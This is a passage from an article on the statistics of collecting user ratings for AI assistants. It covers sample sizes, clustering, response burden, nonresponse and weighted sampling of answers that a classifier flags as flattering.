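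$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.020 and $p_2$ is 0.018. The result is about 73,000. Detecting a fall half as large, to 1.9%, would take about 300,000.

The formula treats every answer as independent, but some people complain often and others never do. With $m$ answers per user, the company has to multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how alike one user's ratings are. The table uses an assumed $\rho$ of 0.05, but the company could calculate the real value from its logs.

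| Answers per user | Answers per group | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73,000 | 73,000 |
| 10 | 106,000 | 10,600 |
| 97 | 424,000 | 4,400 |

The last row uses the average for the 372 Google developers, who would be far too few for a test on their own. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even the largest of these groups would be a tiny share of them.

Testing whether a form changes the ranking of answers takes more data. To detect that the form lowers the complaint rate for flattering answers by 0.2 percentage points but leaves the rate for corrective ones unchanged, the company needs about 150,000 answers of each kind in each group, before allowing for repeated use. If each kind makes up 1% of all answers, the company needs 15 million answers per group.

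### The cost of asking

Asking more of users can reduce the number of ratings. The former Netflix manager argues that five stars made people think too much, so they moved on without rating. GitLab wants feedback that doesn't disrupt its users' work. Claude Code's session survey annoyed at least one programmer enough to publish *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code*, which explains how to switch it off. If annoyed users switch off the requests, even a random sample will miss them. Sterner finds that in online reviews, too, measures against one kind of bias often make another worse.

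This is a good argument against questioning everyone after every rating. But a company can leave the ordinary buttons alone and ask a few randomly chosen users for feedback, because a small representative sample can calibrate a much larger biased one. In the earlier example, where 70% of users were satisfied, the clicks were off by 16 points. A random sample of eight users, if all of them responded, would typically be off by about the same amount, and a sample of several hundred would be far more accurate.

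Some users will not answer the request. If 60% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied ones answered, the sample would put satisfaction at 78%, which is still closer to the true figure than the clicks are. A request that takes one tap to answer should help, and the company should record how many people dismiss it.

Asking users for ratings can be a small burden on them. If Google had asked for a rating after 1% of its assistant's replies, each developer would have received about one request in nine weeks. If developers had answered half of these requests, Google would have collected about 180 ratings, nearly as many as it got from the thumbs buttons.

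A company would need to request ratings more often for rare kinds of answer. It could ask users to rate one in 1,000 ordinary answers and one in 20 of those that a classifier flags as flattering. Because it set these probabilities itself, it would know to count each rating of an ordinary answer 1,000 times and each rating of a flagged answer 20 times. It could keep the form that follows a thumbs-down for finding faults.
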